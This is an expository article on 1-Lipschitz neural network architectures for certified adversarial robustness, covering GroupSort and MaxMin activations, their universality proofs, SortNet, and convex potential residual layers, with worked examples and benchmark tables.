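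MaxMin works here because it folds the plane. It leaves a pair (a, b) alone if a is larger, and otherwise reflects it across the line a = b. Two points on the same side of this crease stay the same distance apart, and two points on opposite sides can only move closer together. Taking the absolute value of one coordinate is also a fold, with the crease along an axis, so MaxMin is the same operation as an absolute value with a 45-degree rotation before and after it. A network with orthogonal weights can include those rotations in its matrices, so it can compute the same functions with either activation.

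MaxMin can also replace ReLU, since it maps the pair (x, 0) to the pair (ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x)). Adding the zeros and discarding the unwanted outputs does not raise the norm of any matrix, so a norm-constrained MaxMin network can compute any function that a norm-constrained ReLU network can.

### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the values at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Unlike in algorithms such as quicksort, the positions compared never depend on the data. Steps on separate pairs can run at the same time.

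Three rounds are enough to sort any four values. Starting from (2, 7, 5, 9) and putting larger values first:

| Round | Positions compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | (7, 2, 9, 5) |
| 2 | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | (9, 5, 7, 2) |
| 3 | 2 with 3 | (9, 7, 5, 2) |

After the second round, the largest value is always in position 1 and the smallest in position 4, so only the middle two can still be out of order.

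Each round is one MaxMin layer. A permutation matrix brings the positions to be compared next to each other, MaxMin swaps any pair that is out of order, and another permutation matrix puts the results back. In the third round, positions 1 and 4 can form the other pair, since they are already in order and MaxMin will not change them. Permutation matrices have Lipschitz constant 1 in both distances, so the product bound stays at 1.

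Anil and colleagues use this construction, with bubble sort as the sorting network, to show that MaxMin layers can reproduce FullSort. Bubble sort with parallel swaps takes n rounds to sort n values, so it takes 1,024 rounds for 1,024 values. A sorting network that Ken Batcher published in 1968 takes 55 rounds for the same number of values.

FullSort can also reproduce MaxMin. A network can sort (1, 2) and (7, 5) separately by adding 100 to the first pair, sorting all four values into (102, 101, 7, 5), and subtracting 100 from the first two. The two activations can therefore compute the same functions, but FullSort sometimes needs far fewer layers. Anil and colleagues found FullSort harder to train.

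### Why GroupSort networks are universal

Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained MaxMin networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Huster and colleagues had asked for this universality property.

In the theorem, the distance between inputs can be Euclidean, but the distance between two vectors of hidden activations is their largest difference in any coordinate. The theorem requires each row of the first weight matrix to have length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix to add up to at most 1. These conditions guarantee that the network is 1-Lipschitz.

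The proof adapts the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about which families of functions can approximate every continuous function. In the restricted version, all members of the family are 1-Lipschitz, and the family needs two properties:

- Closure: if f and h belong to the family, so do their maximum and their minimum.
- Separation: given two inputs x and y, and two values that differ by no more than the distance from x to y, some member takes the first value at x and the second at y.

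To approximate a 1-Lipschitz function g to within ε, we first fix an input x. For every other input y, by separation, some member agrees with g at both x and y, and by continuity it stays below g + ε in a neighborhood of y. The set of inputs is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these neighborhoods cover it. The minimum of the corresponding members is below g + ε everywhere and still equals g at x.

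Each x has such a minimum, which lies above g − ε near x. Again, finitely many of these neighborhoods cover all the inputs. The maximum of the corresponding minima lies above g − ε everywhere and is still below g + ε. Because the family is closed under maxima and minima, it contains this function, which is within ε of g.

MaxMin networks have both properties. One linear layer is enough for separation, because a straight line between the two values has steepness at most 1. For closure, the networks for f and h can run side by side, with their first matrices stacked and their later ones in separate blocks so that the two networks do not mix. The last layer then holds f(x) and h(x), MaxMin sorts them, and the weights (1, 0) or (0, 1) pick out the maximum or the minimum. If one network is shallower, extra layers can make the depths equal, since sorting a sorted pair again changes nothing.

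Stacking matrices does not increase the largest row sum, but it can increase the spectral norm. For example, stacking two 1×1 matrices with entry 1 gives a column with spectral norm √2. In the absolute value example, dividing by √2 solved this problem, and the last layer could recover the lost factor from the minimum only because the minimum was exactly the negative of the maximum.

The proof therefore does not cover networks with spectral norm constraints, which are the ones people usually train. Anil and colleagues found no Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice, but they left the theoretical question open. Eight years later, Brau and colleagues still say that extending the result to the Euclidean setting is not immediate.

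A classifier also needs several outputs. Anil and colleagues extend the theorem to this case when input and output distances are both measured by the largest coordinate difference. For Euclidean distance, one can approximate each output separately, as *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) does for solving differential equations. The Lipschitz bound can then grow by a factor of the square root of the number of outputs, or about 3.2 for ten classes.

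### How large the network must be

The universality proof doesn't limit the size of the network needed. In *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021) derived a limit by writing piecewise linear functions as a maximum of minima. The W-shaped function, for instance, is the largest of −x − 1, min(x + 1, 1 − x) and x − 1. MaxMin layers can find the maximum of m values by repeatedly comparing them in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair, which takes about log₂ m rounds.

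For a 1-Lipschitz function with m straight pieces, each covering a convex region, they prove that a MaxMin network can represent it exactly with

depth at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 and at most 3m² + m − 1 hidden units,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the W-shaped function, m is 4 and the limits are 5 layers and 51 units. The construction with two absolute values needs only 3 layers and 4 units, so the limits can be generous.

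Functions of many inputs are much harder to approximate. To approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, to within ε, the proof requires on the order of (2√d/ε)^(d²) units. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, this is 640,000 units for two inputs and about 70 trillion for three. A known result for unconstrained ReLU networks has d in the exponent instead of d², so the proof may overestimate the size needed. However, the ReLU result applies to smoother functions and does not guarantee that the network is 1-Lipschitz.

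Universality therefore guarantees a close approximation only if the network can be made large enough, and an arbitrary function of thousands of pixels may need a network too large to be practical. ReLU networks under the same constraint, by contrast, cannot closely approximate |x| at any size.

Larger groups reduce the depth needed because each round of the tournament can compare more values. For functions of one input, pairs need a depth of about 2 log₂(1/ε), but groups of size 1/ε need only three layers. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, proved that three layers of weights are enough for FullSort networks in any number of dimensions, using largest-coordinate distance. Two layers seem not to be enough, although they did not prove this. In their experiments, two-layer networks failed to learn a simple function of two inputs,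 made from three flat pieces, that a three-layer network can represent exactly.

Tanielian and colleagues also compared the activations on a small regression problem, fitting sin(15x)/15 from 100 points. Without noise, an unconstrained ReLU network was slightly more accurate than GroupSort. With noise, the ReLU network overfitted and reached a Lipschitz constant of about 2.7, compared with 1 for the true function. A ReLU network with orthogonal weights had a constant well below 1 and predicted worse than the GroupSort network both with and without noise.

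### The Wasserstein experiments

The original experiments date from 2018 and used small networks, but they separate the effect of the activation from that of the weights. Most of them estimate the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, this is the average distance the sand has to travel when we turn one pile into the other as efficiently as possible. It also equals the largest value of

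(average of f over the first distribution) − (average of f over the second)

that any 1-Lipschitz function f can reach. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to maximize this difference gives an estimate from below, up to sampling error, so a higher estimate means that the network came closer to the best function.

Anil and colleagues first chose distributions for which they knew the answer. One puts all its mass at the origin, and the other spreads its mass evenly over a sphere of radius 1. All the mass has to travel a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is exactly 1. The best function is a cone with slope 1. They report the following estimates:

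| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU networks recovered about half the distance, and extra depth helped only a little. MaxMin networks did much better but needed depth, as expected if they must sort pairs over several layers to match a full sort.

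A harder test used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images resembling their training data. Anil and colleagues trained one GAN on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, froze them, and used three-layer networks 720 units wide to estimate the distance between the generated and real images.

| Activation | Weight constraint | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.12 |
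| MaxMin | spectral normalization | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| ReLU | Björck | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | Björck | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | Björck | 2.31 | 2.23 |

On MNIST, switching to MaxMin alone or to nearly orthogonal weights alone improved the estimate by a similar amount, and doing both more than doubled it. This fits the theory, since the gradient keeps its length only if both the activations and the weights preserve it. Nobody knows the true distances, so the table shows which networks did better but not how close their estimates were.

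### Certified accuracy on MNIST

For certification, Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They measured the distance between inputs by the largest difference in any coordinate, fixed the Lipschitz bound at 1,000 and trained for a margin of either 100 or 300. The certified radius in this distance is the margin divided by twice the bound, so a margin of 300 gives a radius of 0.15.

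They published the certified accuracies only as a graph, but they also attacked the networks and tabulated the resulting accuracies. Certified accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under attack, because no valid certificate can cover an image on which an attack succeeds. The table shows accuracy in percent for the networks trained for a margin of 300, and for one trained on attacked images with changes of up to 0.15.

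| Network | No attack | Attack within 0.1 | Attack within 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, margin 300 | 83.1 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| MaxMin, margin 300 | 94.7 | 75.6 | 22.3 |
| Adversarial training | 98.6 | 84.9 | 0.3 |

Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 is therefore at most 29.7% for the ReLU network and 75.6% for the MaxMin network. The MaxMin networks also had larger margins under the same Lipschitz bound, and therefore larger certified radii. The adversarially trained network was more accurate without an attack and at 0.1, but it had no guarantee and failed almost completely at 0.3. Anil and colleagues note that adversarial training needs larger networks than theirs. They also had to adjust the attack for it to work on the MaxMin network, so a better attack might lower that network's figures.

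GroupSort has no general advantage when the Lipschitz constant is unconstrained. When Anil and colleagues trained a standard residual network on CIFAR-10, ReLU reached 95.3% accuracy and MaxMin 94.6%. They also trained a small convolutional network on sets of 300 to 10,000 MNIST images, and even with orthogonal weights, ReLU did better at three of the five set sizes. That network contained max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window and so does not preserve the gradient.

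### What certified networks use now

Groups of two, known as MaxMin, became the usual choice, as in the LiResNets. Anil, Lucas and Grosse, with Li, Haque and others, extended the method to orthogonal convolutions in 2019. With a dedicated GPU routine, MaxMin can run as fast as ReLU.

In January 2026, *LipNeXt* still described MinMax as commonly used, but its own networks use β-Abs, a variant of the absolute value. At one setting, β-Abs matches MinMax up to a rotation. Sorting is also used outside classification. *LipSSD* (2026), a network that locates objects in images, replaces ReLU with GroupSort because activations that preserve the gradient norm can improve accuracy and robustness. SortNet goes back to sorting whole lists and gives each position in the sorted list its own weight.

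Some certified networks still use ReLU, because the proof that rules it out assumes a plain chain of layers. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that suitably built residual networks with ReLU can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

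## SortNet: layers that weight their sorted inputs

SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network for largest-coordinate distance. Under this distance, an attacker may change every value of an image at once, each by up to ε. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. The certified radius is half the margin, so a prediction is safe at ε = 8/255 if its margin is above 16/255, or about 0.063.

Euclidean certificates are a poor substitute, because small changes to every value add up to a large Euclidean distance. Covering ε = 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius about 12 times the customary 36/255. *LipNeXt* reports results for Euclidean radii up to 108/255, which covers changes of just under 2/255 per value. The best certified robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 at that radius, without generated training images, is 49.0%. Networks trained directly for changes of 2/255 now reach 64.6%.

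The mismatch also shows up in the Lipschitz constant. The score (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, but raising every xᵢ by ε raises the score by √d · ε. Its Lipschitz constant in largest-coordinate distance is therefore √d, so a network meant to resist perturbations measured in that distance needs different constraints from the start.

### What ordinary layers cannot compute

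A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in largest-coordinate distance if the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) call a chain of such layers a standard Lipschitz network if its activations are also 1-Lipschitz and act on one number at a time. They asked what these networks can compute.

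They studied it on Boolean data, where every input value is 0 or 1. One such dataset has d + 1 inputs. The all-zeros input has label 0, and the d inputs that contain a single 1 have label 1, so the labels follow the logical OR. Any two of these inputs are exactly 1 apart. A nearest-neighbor classifier can score each class by minus the distance to its closest example, which is a 1-Lipschitz function. On every example the right class scores 0 and the other scores −1, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2.

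No standard Lipschitz network can certify all of these inputs at a radius above 1/(2d). For MNIST images, which have d = 784 pixels, that limit is about 0.0006. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit, using a separate dataset for each function, for AND, majority vote and every other non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which may be why standard Lipschitz networks do badly even on MNIST.

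For inputs between 0 and 1, the counterpart of OR is the maximum and the counterpart of AND is the minimum. Both are order statistics, meaning functions that return the k-th largest of d values. All of them are 1-Lipschitz in this distance. The main theorem concerns approximating them. For any d ≥ 2, any k and any standard Lipschitz network f, however wide or deep, some input x with values between 0 and 1 satisfies

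|f(x) − k-th largest value of x| ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2d).

By the theorem, every standard Lipschitz network with 784 inputs has a worst-case error of at least 0.4994. A function that always returns 1/2 has a worst-case error of at most 0.5, so even the best of these networks barely improves on it.

The proof is short for the maximum. Compare the all-zero input with each of the d inputs that contain a single 1:

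1. Switching on value i changes a first-layer unit by at most |wᵢ|, the size of its weight for that value. Over all d comparisons, the unit's changes add up to at most 1.
2. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge any of these changes.
3. A unit in the next layer combines such units with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its own changes also add up to at most 1. The same holds at every later layer.
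4. The d changes in the output therefore add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is no larger than 1/d.
5. The true maximum rises from 0 to 1 in every comparison. In that one, the network misses at least 1 − 1/d of the rise, so its error at one of the two inputs is at least half of this.

For other values of k, the proof compares inputs that contain k − 1 ones with inputs that contain k ones. The bound cannot be improved, because the average of the inputs plus 1/2 − 1/(2d) approximates the maximum with a worst-case error equal to the bound.

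Anil and colleagues had traced the weakness of ReLU networks to activations that shorten the gradient. The absolute value doesn't shorten it, yet the new theorem covers networks with that activation too. The larger of two numbers shows what goes wrong:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The constraint allows hidden units that compute (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, but adding their outputs takes two weights of 1, twice the permitted total of 1. With Euclidean distance, a 45-degree rotation avoids this problem and makes the absolute value equivalent to MaxMin. The constraint here doesn't allow that rotation, because the absolute weights in each of its rows add up to 1.41.

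A skip connection does not help if the block only averages its input with a standard branch, since the changes in the average still add up to at most 1. The theorem depends on bounding the network layer by layer, so it may not apply to a standard network whose Lipschitz constant comes from a tighter global calculation.

### Why MaxMin needs many layers

MaxMin escapes the theorem because each of its outputs depends on two units, so the total in the proof can double at every activation. Doubling takes a while to make up for a large d. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with M layers has a worst-case error of at least

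1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d

on any order statistic. With 784 inputs, this is 0.495 for four layers and still 0.34 for nine. This is compatible with the universality of GroupSort networks, which allows any depth. A depth proportional to log d is enough for order statistics, but some Boolean functions need a depth proportional to d itself.

Deep MaxMin networks are hard to train, and earlier experiments used at most four layers. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues list a MaxMin network's certified robust accuracy as 79.0% at radius 0.1 and 2.0% at radius 0.3. Lack of depth is a plausible explanation for the drop, although the theorem concerns worst-case inputs rather than digits.

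### Neurons that measure distance

The best networks for this threat before SortNet had no ordinary linear layers. In an ℓ∞-distance network (ℓ∞ is the usual symbol for largest-coordinate distance), each neuron stores a vector w and an offset b and outputs

largest value of |xⱼ − wⱼ| over all j, plus b.

This is the distance from x to w, which can't change by more than x moves. The neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz for any w, so the weights need no constraint during training.

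Such a neuron can compute a maximum directly. If w = (−10, −10, −10) and b = −10, the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) is at distances of 10.2, 10.9 and 10.5 from w in the three coordinates. The neuron takes the largest distance, adds b and returns 0.9.

Two layers of these neurons can represent any order statistic on a bounded set of inputs, and any Boolean function. The k-th largest value is the largest of the minima over all groups of k inputs, so the first layer can compute the minima and the second can take their maximum. Finding the 10th largest of 20 values this way involves 184,756 groups, so using more layers is often better.

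Zhang and colleagues argue that this built-in maximum is why distance networks worked when earlier designs failed. The maximum is only one order statistic, though, and it depends only on the input furthest from its stored value.

### The SortNet neuron

A SortNet neuron uses all of them. It adds its own offset bⱼ to each input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest and returns a weighted sum:

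output = w₁ · (largest |xⱼ + bⱼ|) + w₂ · (second largest) + … + w_d · (smallest), with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

The general definition allows any 1-Lipschitz activation in place of the absolute value. Each weight applies to a position in the sorted list, not to a particular input.

To see that the neuron is 1-Lipschitz, suppose no input changes by more than t. Adding fixed offsets doesn't affect these changes, and taking absolute values can't enlarge them. After sorting, each position in the list has still changed by at most t, by the proof for GroupSort. The weighted sum therefore changes by at most (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) · t, which is at most t, so a network of such neurons is 1-Lipschitz too.

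Setting the first weight to 1 and the others to 0 leaves only the largest |xⱼ + bⱼ|, which makes the neuron an ℓ∞-distance neuron with stored values −bⱼ.

SortNet can imitate GroupSort by using large offsets to keep the groups apart, as FullSort does to reproduce MaxMin. If the offsets also make every value positive, the absolute value has no effect. The weights can then combine the sorted values as the next linear layer of the GroupSort network would, and later offsets remove the constant that the large offsets added. This works whenever the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are.

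### Training without sorting

General neurons require a lot of computation because each has its own offsets and therefore its own list to sort. A layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 neurons, the size that Zhang and colleagues used, would have to sort 5,120 lists of 5,120 numbers for every image.

Their shortcut is to fix the weights as a geometric series,

wᵢ = (1 − ρ) · ρ^(i−1),

where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. These weights add up to slightly less than 1, so the neuron stays 1-Lipschitz. Training adjusts only the offsets. To estimate the weighted sum, the program sets each value |xⱼ + bⱼ| to zero with probability ρ, independently of the others, and takes the maximum of what remains.

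The largest value is the result if it survives, which has probability 1 − ρ. The second largest is the result if the largest drops out and the second survives, which has probability ρ(1 − ρ). In general, the i-th largest is the result if the i − 1 values above it all drop out and it survives, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1). This probability is also the value's weight, so the average result equals the weighted sum.

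If the inputs are (3, −6, 1) and the offsets are (1, −2, 1), the shifted values are (4, −8, 2). Their absolute values in descending order are 8, 4 and 2. With ρ = 1/2, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| What happens | Probability | Maximum | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 survives | 1/2 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 drops out, 4 survives | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 and 4 drop out, 2 survives | 1/8 | 2 | 0.25 |
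| all drop out | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 5.25, which equals 8/2 + 4/4 + 2/8. The method needs non-negative values, which the absolute value guarantees. Otherwise, the zero from a dropped input could exceed the value of an input that was kept.

The average is exact for one neuron but not for a whole network, because the next layer takes absolute values and maxima of noisy inputs. Training with this noise resembles dropout, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may also reduce overfitting. When ρ = 0, nothing is dropped and the network is an ℓ∞-distance network. Zhang and colleagues report a large gain in certified accuracy when ρ is raised above 0 and training is otherwise identical.

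### Results in 2022

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, SortNet consisted of five or six fully connected layers. The table lists certified robust accuracy, in percent, for SortNet, the best ℓ∞-distance networks, and the best methods that propagate bounds through an ordinary ReLU network. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains each unit's output whenever the input is within ε of the original. The ImageNet images are shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

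| Data | Radius | SortNet | ℓ∞-distance network | Bound propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.14 | 97.95 | 97.95 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.40 | 93.20 | 93.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 56.94 | 54.12 | 53.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.39 | 40.06 | 34.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 18.18 | 16.31 | 17.64 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 9.54 | not reported | 8.73 |

The SortNet figures for the two ImageNet datasets and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 come from a hybrid model. A small ordinary network turns SortNet's output into class scores, and bound propagation certifies that network.

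SortNet led in every row, but its lead over distance networks at 8/255 was only 0.33 points. A better training procedure had already raised the distance networks' result there from about 35% to 40%, so training mattered at least as much as the new neuron. A slower method called COLT beat SortNet at 2/255, with 60.5%, but it took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet. SortNet also trained quickly, taking 14 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 70 for the closest bound-propagation method at 8/255.

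### Certified training since then

ReLU networks have since overtaken SortNet on most of these tests, but adversarial training alone does not produce these results. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way that withstood a strong attack at 2/255 on 73.3% of the test images. An exact verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. Training on propagated bounds alone instead makes the network easy to certify but much less accurate.

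Recent methods combine attacks with propagated bounds. CC-IBP calculates the correct class's lead over each rival under an attack and the lead that the propagated bounds guarantee, then trains on a weighted average of the two. The guaranteed lead gets a weight of 1% at 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. De Palma's version, CC-Dist, also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one. After training, the exact verifier certifies the predictions.

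The next table sets CC-Dist against SortNet's published results. It shows certified robust accuracy in percent, with ordinary accuracy in parentheses.

| Data | Radius | SortNet | CC-Dist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 56.94 (67.72) | 64.60 (81.55) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.39 (54.84) | 35.52 (55.13) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 18.18 (25.69) | 27.88 (43.78) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 9.54 (14.79) | 13.96 (28.17) |

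As of February 2026, SortNet still led by almost five points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but was well behind elsewhere. De Palma tuned the methods on the same images used for evaluation, as is customary in this field, but that can't explain gaps this wide.

One likely reason for the exception is that propagated ranges widen as ε grows, so a ReLU network must lose more accuracy to keep them narrow. SortNet's Lipschitz bound, by contrast, is 1 at every radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, on some simple datasets, the simplest form of bound propagation cannot certify enough robustness for any ReLU network.

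A tighter certificate would hardly help SortNet at this radius. Its certified accuracy is 40.39% and its accuracy under attack was 41.50%, so the certificate misses at most 1.1 points of real robustness. A much higher score would require a more robust network. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reaches 74% under attack, though it has no guarantee and was trained with 300 million generated images.

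More data helps SortNet, up to a point. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added up to 10 million generated images to its training set, which raised its CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 to 41.78% and its CIFAR-100 result from 9.20% to 17.28%. Dropout helped only on the original data, where removing it lowered the result by more than two points. The best result with generated images came from a network without dropout, which suggests that overfitting had limited SortNet.

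SortNet also remains faster to verify. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist takes about 3 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, 30 hours at 2/255, and two weeks for the 50,000 ImageNet images. The hardware differed from that used for SortNet, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between hours and SortNet's 8 seconds.

The tests have hardly changed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) uses the same radii for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and trains a seven-layer convolutional network like De Palma's. SortNet has no convolutional version; Zhang and colleagues left that as an open problem. Its layers connect every input to every neuron, so doubling the width quadruples the computation, and Altstidl and colleagues found that larger versions needed too much computation to try.

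## Residual layers built never to expand distances

SortNet keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1 by replacing ordinary linear layers. In Euclidean distance, a residual network can keep its matrices and ReLUs and still be 1-Lipschitz if each block combines the skip connection and the branch in a way that does not expand distances. Adding the two without scaling them down does not work, because each block can then double distances.

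### Averaging instead of adding

The simplest repair is to output a weighted average,

αx + (1 − α)g(x), with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose g is 1-Lipschitz and two inputs lie a distance d apart. The skip connection contributes at most αd to the distance between the outputs and the branch at most (1 − α)d, so the outputs are at most d apart.

The branches can even have a constant K above 1 if their weight shrinks as the network gets deeper. In a network of N blocks, give each branch the weight 1/N and each skip connection the weight 1 − 1/N. Each block then has a constant of at most 1 + (K − 1)/N, and since 1 + t is never larger than eᵗ, the whole network has a constant of at most

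(1 + (K − 1)/N)ᴺ ≤ e^(K−1).

For K = 2, the limit is e (about 2.72), whether the network has twelve blocks or a thousand. Twelve ordinary blocks with the same branches have a bound of 3¹² = 531,441.

But averaging weakens the gradient. Two vectors of length 1 have an average of length 1 only if they point the same way, so the block passes a gradient back at full length only where the branch and the skip connection pass back the same gradient. If every branch rotates its input by 90 degrees, an equally weighted average keeps 71% of the gradient's length, and twelve such blocks keep 1/64 of it. With a branch weight of 1/12, the twelve blocks keep 37%, but each branch receives only a twelfth of the gradient that reaches its block, which slows its training.

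A small branch weight also limits what the blocks can compute. With 1-Lipschitz branches and a weight of 1/N, each block multiplies every distance by at least 1 − 2/N. Twelve blocks therefore keep at least 11% of every distance, so they cannot map two different inputs to the same output. This means they cannot compute |x|, which is the same for x and −x.

Averaging is still good enough for some practical networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a 1-Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Wherever this version adds N signals, it divides the sum by N, so it halves a residual sum. On photographs of street scenes, it labeled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture without constraints. The average overlap between predicted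 and true regions fell much further, from 64.6% to 51.8%. These losses come from all the Lipschitz constraints together, so they don't measure the effect of averaging alone.

That network's predictions were too fragile to certify at useful radii. A version trained for larger margins had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at radius 0.1 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing reached 83.1% but took about a minute.

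### A step downhill

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a block that is 1-Lipschitz without averaging. Their convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The branch uses the same matrix twice, and the block subtracts the result.

The layer is a step of gradient descent. Let w₁ to wₖ be the rows of W and consider the function

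f(x) = ½ · Σ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)².

The function f is convex, meaning that it curves upward or stays straight in every direction. Its gradient is Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), so the layer moves x downhill on f with a step size of 2/‖W‖².

The one-dimensional case shows why such a step never pushes two points apart. The gradient of x²/2 is x, so a step of size h turns x into (1 − h)x. Distances shrink when h is between 0 and 2. At h = 2, every point lands on its mirror image across the minimum, so distances stay the same. Distances grow when h is greater than 2.

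The general proof compares two inputs that differ by d. Let s be the resulting change in the list of ReLU outputs, and let h be the step size. The outputs of the layer differ by d − hWᵀs, and the squared length of this difference is

‖d‖² − 2h · (Wd) · s + h² · ‖Wᵀs‖².

1. ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so each entry of s has the same sign as the matching entry of Wd and is no larger. Therefore (Wd) · s is at least ‖s‖².
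2. The transpose has the same spectral norm as W, so ‖Wᵀs‖² is at most ‖W‖² · ‖s‖².
3. The squared length is therefore at most ‖d‖² − h · (2 − h‖W‖²) · ‖s‖².

For any h from 0 to 2/‖W‖², the subtracted term is at least zero, so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs. The proof works for any activation with slopes between 0 and 1. It uses the same fact about ReLU as LipSDP does, but applies it when designing the layer, so there is no semidefinite program to solve afterwards.

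The 1 + K rule is too loose to establish this guarantee. The branch can have a constant of 2, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3 for a block whose constant is at most 1.

### Folding with ReLU

With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes

x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|.

The residual block x − 2 ReLU(x) leaves negative inputs unchanged and flips the sign of positive ones, so 3 becomes 3 − 6 = −3. Anil and colleagues proved that plain ReLU chains whose matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 cannot compute this function. The residual block can because its skip connection supplies a slope of 1, and its branch subtracts 2 from that slope when the input is positive.

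With more than one input and a single row w, the layer folds space along a flat crease. If w = (−1, 1)/√2, the fold is the same as MaxMin, so the input (2, 5) becomes (2 + 3, 5 − 3) = (5, 2).

A layer with many rows can still shrink distances. Where all its units are on, if W stretches a direction by a factor s, the layer multiplies that direction by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖². This multiplier is −1 for the direction W stretches most, so the layer preserves lengths in that direction. It is zero for a direction that W stretches by 71% of the maximum, so the layer erases any difference in that direction. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that the true constant of their networks may be well below 1, which would make the certificates smaller than necessary.

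The layer also needs an accurate estimate of ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues use power iteration, with one round per training step and 100 rounds for certification. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so its estimate can be too low, which makes the layer's step too long. An estimate 5% too low lets the layer stretch some distances by 22%.

Meunier and colleagues arrived at this design by treating depth as time, so that each input follows a path through the network. One part of the motion can change the distance between two paths, and the other only rotates their difference. The first part never increases the distance if it moves downhill on a convex function. But a network moves in discrete steps, and a straight step along a circle's tangent ends outside the circle. This is why an ordinary residual block whose branch rotates its input by 90 degrees stretches distances by a factor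 of √2. A step whose direction is computed from the average of the positions before and after it stays on the circle. This step yields the Cayley transform, the basis of an existing type of orthogonal layer.

### A separate step size for each unit

CPL uses one step size for all its units, and the unit with the largest weights can force it to be small. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, proved that each unit can have its own. Their general layer is

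x − 2Wᵀ T⁻¹ ReLU(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries t₁ to tₖ, so unit i takes a step of size 2/tᵢ. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if every list of numbers s satisfies

‖Wᵀs‖² ≤ t₁s₁² + t₂s₂² + … + tₖsₖ².

Setting every tᵢ to ‖W‖² satisfies this condition and gives CPL. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, instead uses

tᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢ · wⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the q's are positive numbers that training adjusts along with the weights.

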